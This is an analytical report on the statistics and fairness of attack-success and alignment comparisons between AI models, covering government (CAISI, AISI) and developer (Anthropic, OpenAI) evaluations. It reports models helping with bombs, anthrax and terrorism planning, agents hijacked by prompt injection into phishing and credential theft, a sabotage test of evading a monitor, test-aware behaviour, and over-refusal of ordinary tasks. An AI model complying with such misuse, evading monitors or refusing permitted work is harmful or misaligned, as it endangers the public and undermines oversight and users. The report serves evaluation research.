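A set of good prompts is still only a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, would contain the true value about 95% of the time. For rates near 0% or 100%, statisticians often use the Wilson interval, because the simplest textbook formula gives a width of zero when every attempt succeeds. With n prompts and an observed rate p, the Wilson interval is

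(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

In Cisco's test, 43 of 50 prompts succeeded against GPT-4o, an observed rate of 86% with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 93%. All 50 succeeded against R1, which gives an interval of about 93% to 100%. With 400 prompts, an observed rate of 86% would have an interval of about 82% to 89%.

Both models faced the same 50 prompts, so comparing their verdicts prompt by prompt is more informative than comparing their two intervals, which just meet. The models got different verdicts on seven prompts, and all seven went against the same model. If the models were equally weak, each disagreement would be equally likely to go against either one, and all seven would go against the same model only 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 1.6%, of the time. The choice of prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

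An interval also depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the choice of questions adds variation. NIST illustrates this with 22 leading models on three benchmarks, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

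Those benchmarks tested capability, but the distinction matters just as much for attacks. Model A's rate on a fixed set of prompts has no uncertainty, since the same prompts succeed every time. Its rate on similar prompts is still uncertain, and repeating the old prompts doesn't reduce that uncertainty. For Model B, repeating an old prompt is as informative as trying a new one. If a tester makes 50 attempts at each of 20 prompts, the 1,000 results for Model A are only as informative as 20 independent results, and treating them as 1,000 would make the interval much too narrow.

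NIST recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation in repeated answers to the same question. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, but their answers to each question were more consistent on one set than on the other. An average alone doesn't show this difference, or the one between Models A and B.

The agency's draft guidance, AI 800-2, came out for public comment in January 2026 and is described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University, the draft names the same two sources of variation and says high-stakes assessments may need to look at the worst case instead of the average. The Princeton researchers want testers to report the two separately. The draft concentrates on capability but says many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness.

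These intervals don't account for mistakes that would recur in every sample, such as harmless prompts that the tester has labelled harmful, a grader that misreads one model's style, an attack too weak to find the real faults, or a configuration the public never uses. More data can make the wrong result look more certain. If the true rate is 50% but the grader's errors raise the measured rate to 60%, a test with 10,000 prompts will give an interval of about 59% to 61%.

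### How a grader's errors can favour one model

A grader can make two kinds of mistake: it can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. If it catches a share T of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share F of the harmless ones, then with one attempt per prompt the expected attack success rate is

T × α + F × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that are equally easy to break and a grader that is 80% accurate on each. The values of T and F below follow from the paper's figures.

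| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers the grader catches (T) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers it wrongly flags (F) | 16% | 30% |
| Grader's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Y looks 14 points worse only because the grader flags its answers more readily. The grader's overall accuracy is the same for both models, so reporting it wouldn't reveal the problem. A tester who knew T and F for each model could correct the result with α = (observed rate − F) / (T − F), which gives 50% for both.

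Graders treat models differently in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) noticed that two of their graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, which of two other Claude models looked safer depended on the grader. A grader based on fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a grader based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

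Graders may also favour text from their own model, a bias that Chouldechova and colleagues cite from earlier research. This is a possible weakness in DeepSeek's assessment of R1, where GPT-4o was both the grader and one of the models tested. DeepSeek gives a single figure for the grader's agreement with people, so readers can't tell whether the grader made more errors on some models than on others.

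*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four automated graders against human labels for more than 6,000 answers from four open-weight models. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, where random guessing would be right half the time, HarmBench's own grader correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain prompts and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

That result probably exaggerates how bad graders are in ordinary tests. People labelled only the answers that another automated grader had flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals that graders get right. The paper also gives inconsistent totals for its labels. It is stronger evidence that a grader's accuracy changes from model to model than that graders are generally no better than chance. It also found that graders could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong, so adding more graders doesn't reliably prevent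 errors.

False alarms add up over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the grader wrongly flags 1% of its harmless ones, then after 50 independent attempts per prompt, the grader will have flagged at least one answer for about 39% of prompts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied on many attempts had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

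A detailed but wrong answer can also count as a successful attack. Many graders look for signs that the model complied, such as a confident tone and a list of steps, and don't check whether the steps would work. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also judged whether the model had tried to comply, so they could mark instructions as harmful even if the instructions would fail in practice.

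An incompetent answer to a harmful request should count as a successful attack if the tester wants to know whether the model's refusals hold, but not if the tester wants to know whether the attacker got useful help. Under the first criterion, a weak model that answers everything badly can have a higher attack success rate than a strong model that occasionally gives a correct and dangerous answer.

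Attack success rates also depend on how testers count partial answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly successful attacks as successes. A tester who counted only complete answers would report a lower rate from the same transcripts.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the UK and the US. It tells testers to use the same graders and criteria for every model and to check automated scores against human judgements, but it excludes tests of safeguards and refusals. The same grader's errors can differ between models, so Chouldechova and colleagues also want testers to measure them separately for each model and, where relevant, for each attack method.

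### Whether imperfect rates can still guide a decision

A company that must choose a model this month can't wait for perfect measurements. It might reasonably prefer a flawed attack success rate to a guess, and might argue that a flawed test will usually rank models correctly if its flaws affect them all alike.

The formula for grader error supports part of this argument. If T and F are the same for every model, and T is larger than F, the expected rate rises with the true rate. An inaccurate grader then shrinks the gaps between models but still ranks the models in the right order.

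A grader's errors can also differ between models but be too small to matter. Suppose a grader misses at most 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flags at most 20% of harmless ones, whichever model wrote them. With one attempt per prompt, its errors can create a gap of at most 20 points between two equally safe models. If a large test with the same prompts and the same attack finds a gap of 60 points, the true gap is at least 50. A buyer could safely act on that result if the prompts resembled the misuse the buyer worried about.

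But setting such a limit requires checking the grader on each model, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely do this. Without that check, even a sizeable gap can mislead. The ChatGPT-based grader put Claude Haiku 28 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the rule-based grader put it 16 points below. Differences in the number of attempts can distort the comparison even more, raising Model B's rate from 5% to 92% without any grader error.

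The objection is therefore strongest for large gaps between models that one tester has attacked in the same way. It is much weaker when a reader takes one company's rate from its own report and a rival's from a different report. It also supports only the ranking of the models. A ranking may be enough for a company choosing between two customer-service chatbots, but a developer deciding whether to release a model with dangerous knowledge of biology needs to know how often a determined attacker would succeed.

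Some decisions don't need an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests that look only for examples of failure, since one verified harmful answer proves the safeguards can fail. A developer can start fixing that fault without knowing whether a rival's model fails more often.

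## US and UK government comparisons of rival models

Government testers have some advantages over other outsiders who compare rival models. They don't sell a model of their own, and developers sometimes lend them versions that the public never sees. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the US Department of Commerce, has published such comparisons since 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it shared most of its results in the first two years only within government and with AI companies.

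### DeepSeek against four American models

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 public and private benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, while the American models responded to 8%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the DeepSeek models gave detailed answers about phishing, malware and other forbidden uses in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models.

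CAISI gave much more detail than Amodei had, naming the versions on both sides and publishing rates. The 86-point gap is too wide for ordinary sampling or grading errors to explain. The result supports Amodei's view that DeepSeek's safeguards were unusually weak. It doesn't test his claim about hard-to-find information on bioweapons, because the 94% covers malicious requests in general and doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

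The 8% is harder to interpret because it combines several American models. A separate figure for gpt-oss would be especially useful because OpenAI publishes that model's weights, so CAISI could run it the same way as DeepSeek's models. TechRepublic writes that CAISI ran the models from local weights and not through the vendors' services, but this can't be true of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, whose weights are secret. CAISI must have reached them through a hosted service, and protections around the models may account for part of the gap.

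CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, or prompt injection against an AI agent working for a user. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's summary gives the ratio but not the two rates behind it, and Enkrypt AI did the same for R1.

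Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said that the report showed American AI dominating and that DeepSeek's weakness made reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Part of that weakness was a lack of capability. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's model was a worse product, but being worse at hacking also made it less useful to criminals, and therefore safer in the capability sense.

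### Two reports that didn't test safeguards

CAISI's next two reports on Chinese models contain no results on refusals or jailbreaks, so they are not evidence about how readily those models help with a weapon. The December 2025 report covered the capabilities, political censorship and popularity of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The May 2026 report covered the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026).

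The V4 Pro report does show how CAISI turns many test results into one capability score. It borrows a method from school examinations, *item response theory*, in which each model i has a capability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model succeeds is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then rescales them so that each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95% margin of error of just under 30 points. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by roughly 14, so on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

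The score gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so it is weak evidence about biological weapons in particular. It also depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, but on CAISI's it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 were nearly level on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions (90% and 91%). But on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Results like these are a good reason to give weight to private tests even when outsiders can't inspect them.

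### GLM-5.2 and the sensitive biology questions

CAISI returned to safeguards in July with its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. It compared the model's safeguards with those of GPT-5.5, several versions of Anthropic's Opus, and Chinese models including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

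GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. It also gave more detail than the American models did. This was true with and without a public jailbreak.

The report supports that order but gives outsiders little evidence for judging the size of the gaps. Its table of scores, which includes a margin of error for nearly every figure, covers only capability tests. For the biology results, bar charts show the share of answers that grader models marked "fully compliant", and box plots show the amount of detail. CAISI describes the biology benchmark in two sentences, as a private set of "select sensitive biological queries" that "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy".

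CAISI doesn't give the number of questions. If GLM-5.2 had answered a third of them, for instance, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 51% with 30 questions, and from about 28% to 39% with 300. A reader needs to know the number of questions to judge whether GLM-5.2 really refuses more than its Chinese rivals. The larger gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models is less likely to be due to chance.

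It is also unclear what "sensitive" means for the biology questions. In its cyber test, CAISI used requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorized purpose, since many hacking tasks have honest uses. It doesn't say that the biology questions had such a purpose. If a vaccine researcher might ask some of them, part of the American models' better result could be over-refusal. Testing the models on a matched set of harmless questions would have shown how much.

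CAISI measured detail by counting the keywords in each answer that were relevant to the request, using a separate marking guide for each question. This is a sensible check on the compliance rate, because a model can appear to comply while saying nothing useful. But keywords don't show that an answer is correct, so the test measures how much the models were willing to say about sensitive biology, not how much they helped.

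CAISI calls GLM-5.2 "moderately robust" to public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. In biology, though, GLM-5.2 already answered questions without a jailbreak far more often than the American models did. A jailbreak can make less difference to a model that already answers, so the fact that jailbreaks didn't draw out more is weak evidence of good protection.

CAISI disclosed more about its cyber test. It gave each model 30 malicious requests, one message at a time, then repeated them with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with and without the jailbreak. CAISI then gave it ten longer tasks that involved building a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. GLM-5.2 never refused, in up to 300 turns per task. Apparently, it refused requests that stated a criminal purpose but not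 the same kind of work when no such purpose was stated. A tester who used only one of these tests would have called its cyber safeguards either good or absent, depending on the test.

The center has since worked on a test whose size is public. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, and in October its partner Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI tested about 30 models on the benchmark's 600 questions, which it keeps private. DualChem also measures accuracy, and the models generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use.

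### Hosted models against downloaded ones

CAISI ran the American and Chinese models in different ways, and explains the difference in an appendix.

| | American models | GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Where they ran | Cloud services | CAISI's own cloud servers, from downloaded weights |
| Model-level safeguards | On | On |
| System-level safeguards in the safeguard tests | On, as for the general public | None added, as when a user hosts the model |
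| System-level safeguards in the capability tests | Off | None added |

The safeguard tests therefore compared American models and the protections around them with Chinese models on their own. Suppose two developers train their models equally well, so that each model refuses 60% of sensitive questions and would answer the other 40%. One developer offers its model only through a service with a classifier that blocks 90% of the questions the model would answer. The other publishes its model's weights. A tester would get answers to 4% of the questions from the service and 40% from the downloaded model, a tenfold difference due entirely to the classifier.

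CAISI's comparison measures which model answers more of these questions when each is used in the form people can readily get. This is a fair way to compare the risk of misuse, because a person with bad intentions doesn't care whether a refusal comes from training or from a classifier, and anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without Z.ai's involvement.

The comparison can't show that Z.ai trained its model less carefully than Anthropic or OpenAI did. To find out, CAISI would have to test all the models without system-level safeguards. It already had versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without those safeguards, which it used for its capability tests. If the developers had allowed it, CAISI could have run the biology questions on those versions to separate the effect of training from the effect of the classifiers.

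The comparison also can't show how safe Z.ai's own online service is. CAISI didn't test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's services, and warns that doing so might give different results, especially for safeguards. The difference could be large, as it was between R1 alone and R1 with DeepSeek's risk control.

The ranking of the Chinese models against each other doesn't have this problem, because CAISI ran all of them from downloaded weights with nothing added. GLM-5.2's lower compliance rate therefore probably reflects better refusal training, if the test had enough questions.

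### Why prompts understate the risk from open weights

CAISI describes its safeguard results for open-weight models as a lower bound because it measured only how easily a user could misuse the models through prompts. Someone who has downloaded a model can also alter it. One method is *abliteration*, which finds the internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. Another is to train the model further on examples in which it complies.

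An attacker will use whichever method works best. If jailbreak prompts get answers to 30% of dangerous questions and an altered copy answers 95%, the attacker can get 95%. The prompt test gives only a minimum, and the true figure may be much higher. CAISI didn't test any altered copies. In its 2026 study of open-weight models, RAND concluded that many capable actors could obtain one and remove its safeguards.

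A prompt test can also underestimate how vulnerable a closed model is, since someone may later find a better jailbreak. But users can't edit a closed model's weights, and the developer can add a classifier or close an account after release. The same compliance rate is therefore more reassuring for a closed model than for an open one.

GLM-5.2's advantage in refusals over its Chinese rivals disappears if someone alters the weights. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, so a tampered GLM-5.2 could have been more dangerous than a tampered rival. CAISI's report doesn't show whether this is also true for biology, because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within the margin of error of each other on the report's two science benchmarks, and neither benchmark tests dangerous biology.

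Developers of open-weight models seldom fill this gap themselves. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that most evaluation practices suit closed models and miss the particular risks of open ones. They reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family's evaluations met all four of the standards they propose, and most families' evaluations met none.

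### A joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Moonshot AI's next model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

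The two institutes add that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off so that the testers could measure their full capability. The assessment therefore compares what the models can do, but not their safeguards.

Comparing scores from different reports can also mislead. On ExploitBench, a public test of building exploits, CAISI's July 8 report gave GLM-5.2 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. The joint assessment, published about two weeks later, gives the same model 24% on the same benchmark and doesn't explain the change. Kimi K3's 32% is higher than either figure, but a model that scored 23% would rank above GLM-5.2 using the first score and below it using the second.

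### Britain's figures without names

AISI says that its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 18, 2025), is meant to illustrate broad trends and not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". The report still describes large differences between them. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, but the strength of safeguards varied greatly with the provider, the type of request and whether the model's weights were open.

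Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's explanation that the differences usually depend on how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI also noticed that more capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. A buyer therefore can't assume that the most advanced model is the best protected, and AISI doesn't say which companies have made the effort.

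AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, which it calls Model A and Model B. It measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, and Model B took about 40 times as long as Model A.

The two jailbreaks worked about equally well once the expert had found them, so attack success rates alone would have made the models look equally weak and missed the fortyfold difference in the effort needed to break them. Effort is the more useful measure for a government that wants to know whether companies can make misuse harder, but it is rougher because it depends on the testers' skill and luck. AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because measuring compliance doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

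Because Model A and Model B are anonymous, readers can't tell which company did better, or even whether the models come from different companies. They could be an older and a newer product of the same company, in which case the figure shows that one developer improved and provides no information about its rivals. If they come from two companies, the one that did worse may simply have started work on its safeguards later.

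CAISI's biology result names the models but gives few details of the test, while AISI's clearly measures the difference but doesn't name the models. CAISI's is more useful to someone choosing a model, who can act on even a rough ranking but not on a figure for unnamed models. It is also easier to disprove, because Z.ai can dispute what CAISI says about GLM-5.2, and anyone with their own biology questions can download the model and try them. Another way to check is SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, which publishes refusal results for models from many developers. Only AISI and the companies concerned can check a claim about Model A.

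AISI's approach still has a practical advantage. Companies give it access to their systems and work with it to fix the weaknesses it finds, and they would probably be more reluctant if it publicly ranked them afterwards. If AISI had insisted on naming the companies, the 40-fold figure might never have existed. That figure is good evidence that safeguards against biological misuse can get much stronger in a short time, but it can't be used to decide which company's safeguards are strongest.

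### Whether a government can judge its own country's companies

The obvious objection to CAISI's comparisons is that the US government wants American companies to win. Lutnick presented the 2025 report as a test of "American vs. adversary AI". The center's current statement of its duties includes representing US interests abroad and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the center probably has a political agenda. It points out that CAISI's V4 Pro report showed the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while an index from the independent company Artificial Analysis showed it fairly steady.

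CAISI's reports contain much that someone promoting American products would have left out. It found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after reporting in 2025 that an American model was cheaper. It also reported that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. In that test, it picked the best of 31 attacks for each model on one set of scenarios and measured that attack's success rate on another, so that a lucky result in the first set wouldn't count.

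CAISI also tried to show the Chinese models at their best. It used the settings that the developers recommend, and reproduced some of their published scores to check that it had set up the models correctly. For the mathematics tests, it used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower. It committed to its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results. Lutnick's statement about the 2025 report claimed much more than his own testers did. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes a disclaimer in which CAISI says that it isn't asserting any model's superiority "on any specific task or in general".

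FAR.AI also found DeepSeek's safeguards weak, as did DeepSeek's own researchers when they tested R1 without risk control. CAISI's 94% figure is therefore very unlikely to be due to national bias.

This defence is weaker for the GLM-5.2 biology result, because outsiders can't rerun a private test of unknown size. A government's interest can also affect which questions it asks without affecting the scores. The Action Plan tells CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so the public sees their weaknesses in more detail than those of American models. CAISI disclosed that it compared hosted American models with downloaded Chinese ones. That choice was defensible, but it favoured the American side.

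Testing by a second institute could remove much of the doubt without making any dangerous questions public. CAISI could give its biology questions to AISI, which already tests models for biological misuse and has worked with CAISI on Kimi K3. AISI could then run the questions on the American models with and without their classifiers, and on GLM-5.2 both as a downloaded model and through Z.ai's service.

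## Developers that rank their own models or test each other's

In June and early July 2025, two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on August 27. Most of the tests concerned *alignment*, which is how far a model behaves as its developer and users intend. They covered whether a model would help with crimes, lie, flatter people or take drastic action that nobody asked for.

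### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also tested its own models for comparison. Both used the public developer APIs, and each relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other's tests could run. The results therefore don't show how safe ChatGPT or the Claude app was.

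Anthropic used a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals as the tester. It played the user, starting from 250 short scenario descriptions. It could also write the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a business gives a model before a conversation starts, and invent the results of any tools the model being tested tried to use. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 also scored the transcripts, without seeing which model produced each one unless the model named itself.

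GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied with clearly harmful requests when the system prompt encouraged it. In these tests, their responses included help with buying nuclear materials on the dark web, recipes for improvised bombs, and advice on planning terrorist attacks on sporting events or dams. A direct request was usually enough, though some requests took several tries or a flimsy excuse such as research. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

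Anthropic then ran a different automated tester 50 times on each model, with no set scenarios and mostly short conversations. GPT-4.1 told a simulated user, who claimed to be working on a government security assessment, how to weaponize anthrax. Claude gave this answer one of the highest harm scores, but Bowman and colleagues don't report that a weapons specialist checked it. The answer is therefore evidence that GPT-4.1 was willing to help, but not that its instructions would work. In this second test, o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models, although it had often matched or beaten them in the first, so its rank against Claude depended on which tester Anthropic used.

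Anthropic also counted over-refusals and found clear ones in about 4% of o3's transcripts and less than 1% of Sonnet 4's. In one scenario, o3 was supposed to be a security assistant but wouldn't even review a requirements document.

OpenAI's tests were more varied:

| OpenAI's test | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep a password in the system prompt secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
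| Follow the system prompt when the user contradicts it | Both Claude models slightly ahead of o3, and further ahead of the rest |
| Resist jailbreaks on forbidden questions | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of Claude; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly worse |
| Act as a maths tutor and never give the answer | o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 without reasoning did very well; Opus 4 with reasoning was far behind Sonnet |
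| Answer factual questions without web access | Claude declined up to 70%; OpenAI's models usually answered more, with more right and more wrong |
| Avoid deceptive or forbidden actions in 13 stressful scenarios | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; almost no difference between the companies |

The 70% comes from questions about facts, such as someone's date of birth, rather than from dangerous requests, and Claude mostly replied that it didn't have reliable information. On one of the two tests, Sonnet 4 declined 81% of questions about music and 33% of those about history. Claude and o3 had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers on that test, so which did better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. For example, two models might each be right half the time when they answer, but one answers 30 questions out of 100 and the other answers all of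 them. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the cautious model scores 15 − 30 = −15 and the other scores 50 − 100 = −50. If a wrong answer does only half as much harm as a right one does good, they score 7.5 and 25, so the model that answers everything does better.

### A grader that misjudged the rival

OpenAI's jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. An automated grader rated how bad each answer was, and the reported score reflected only the worst tenth of the results. By that score, Claude was slightly less robust than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader.

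The grader tended to make mistakes when a model steered the user towards something lawful instead of bluntly refusing. One prompt came from a landlord who wanted a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. The grader counted Sonnet 4's outright refusal as a success. It counted Opus 4's response as a failure, although Opus 4 had listed legal criteria such as credit history and told the landlord to apply them to everyone. These errors affected every model, but the two Claude models most.

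Scoring only the worst results makes this problem worse. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the grader wrongly gives 5% of its answers the lowest possible mark. Those mistakes make up about half of the worst tenth, so a model that deserves a score of 1 gets about 0.5.

If OpenAI had published the score without reading the transcripts, it would have unintentionally made its rival look worse. OpenAI also found an error that made Claude look safer. Claude resisted some attacks in languages such as Guarani, apparently because it didn't understand the request. A model that knew the language better would lose that protection.

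### What the two reports can't settle

Bowman and colleagues aimed for broad impressions rather than a precise ranking, partly because they knew their own models better and had more access to them. OpenAI also warned against sweeping claims and said it wasn't attempting an "apples-to-apples" comparison.

The two reports can't be merged into one table either, because the developers often tested different configurations of the same model. Anthropic switched Claude's extended reasoning off in its main test, while OpenAI usually left it on. The tutoring result suggests that this setting can change results a great deal, sometimes in an unexpected direction.

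Anthropic's software also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. It passed tool commands as plain text in a format built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues don't think this changed the misuse results much. The software also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which mattered more in a test of sabotage, where a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Claude succeeded far more often and so looked more dangerous, but mostly because it was more competent overall under this set-up. Failing to bring out the full abilities of OpenAI's models may therefore have made them look safer than they were.

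The summary of Anthropic's report puts both o3 and o4-mini level with or ahead of Anthropic's own models overall, but the body groups o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse in many respects, including cooperation with misuse. Quoting only the summary would give o4-mini too much credit.

The most trustworthy finding is that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were weak against misuse. Anthropic found this with simulated conversations and OpenAI found it with jailbreaks, even though OpenAI had good reason to prefer a different result. Each company also published findings that favoured the other, which is some evidence of good faith. By the time they published, both companies had newer models that they said had improved, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1, but the exchange had not tested either one.

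Bowman and colleagues expected such joint work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes a lot of organising. They thought publishing test materials for everyone to use would scale better.

### "The best-aligned frontier model by any developer"

Anthropic made a bolder comparison three months later. In its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025), Anthropic calls the model "the most robustly aligned model we have released to date" and adds that it suspects the model is the best-aligned by any developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model makes the same claim, qualified with "likely" in one place and "we suspect" in another.

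The largest body of evidence for Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.5 can't support the comparison with rivals, because it comes from an audit that covered only Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out about 1,800 simulated investigations of each model and scored them on more than twenty measures. Opus 4.5's score for misaligned behaviour was over 60% lower than Opus 4.1's. Anthropic says the audit is in many ways specific to Claude models.

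To compare its models with rivals', Anthropic used Petri, a version of the audit that works on any company's models. It ran 362 investigations per model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as testers. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 graded the transcripts, and Anthropic averaged their scores. Opus 4.5 consistently led on the safety measures, and its closest competitors were mostly two other Claude models.

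Anthropic published a chart of average scores on five measures, with 95% confidence intervals, and named its testers and graders. It also disclosed that it tested a preview of Opus 4.5 and used an unfinished update of Petri, so neither matched the version available to the public. The written account doesn't give the rivals' reasoning settings. The card includes conversations in which early versions of Opus 4.5 misbehaved, but no transcripts from the comparison with rivals, so readers can't see what a rival did to get a bad score.

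The blogger thezvi reviewed the card in *Claude Opus 4.5*. He agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict but doubted some of the scores behind it. In the Petri chart, Google's Gemini 3 Pro did well on sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise), deceiving users and *evaluation awareness*, a model's tendency to remark that it may be in a test. In his experience, however, Gemini 3 Pro constantly suspected it was being tested, even without cause. If he is right, Petri missed something important about that model, and the model's other scores may be off too, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

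Anthropic checked whether its own model behaves better when it recognises a test. It suppressed Opus 4.5's internal signs of that recognition and concluded that the model would behave only slightly worse without it. A developer can't run this check on a rival's model through a public interface.

The same reviewer complained that Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro named tests without giving the results, and that Anthropic's card did the same in several places. Critics can find more to fault in a 150-page report than in a brief overview, so a company doesn't deserve more trust just because its shorter report has fewer visible flaws.

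### The claim about prompt injection

In the launch post, Anthropic also claims that Opus 4.5 resists prompt injection better than any rival's leading model. This claim has better support in one respect, because Gray Swan, not Anthropic, built the benchmark and ran the test. Gray Swan reported success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts, so a reader can compare models after the same number of attempts. Opus 4.5 did best, and according to thezvi, a single attempt against it succeeded 4.7% of the time.

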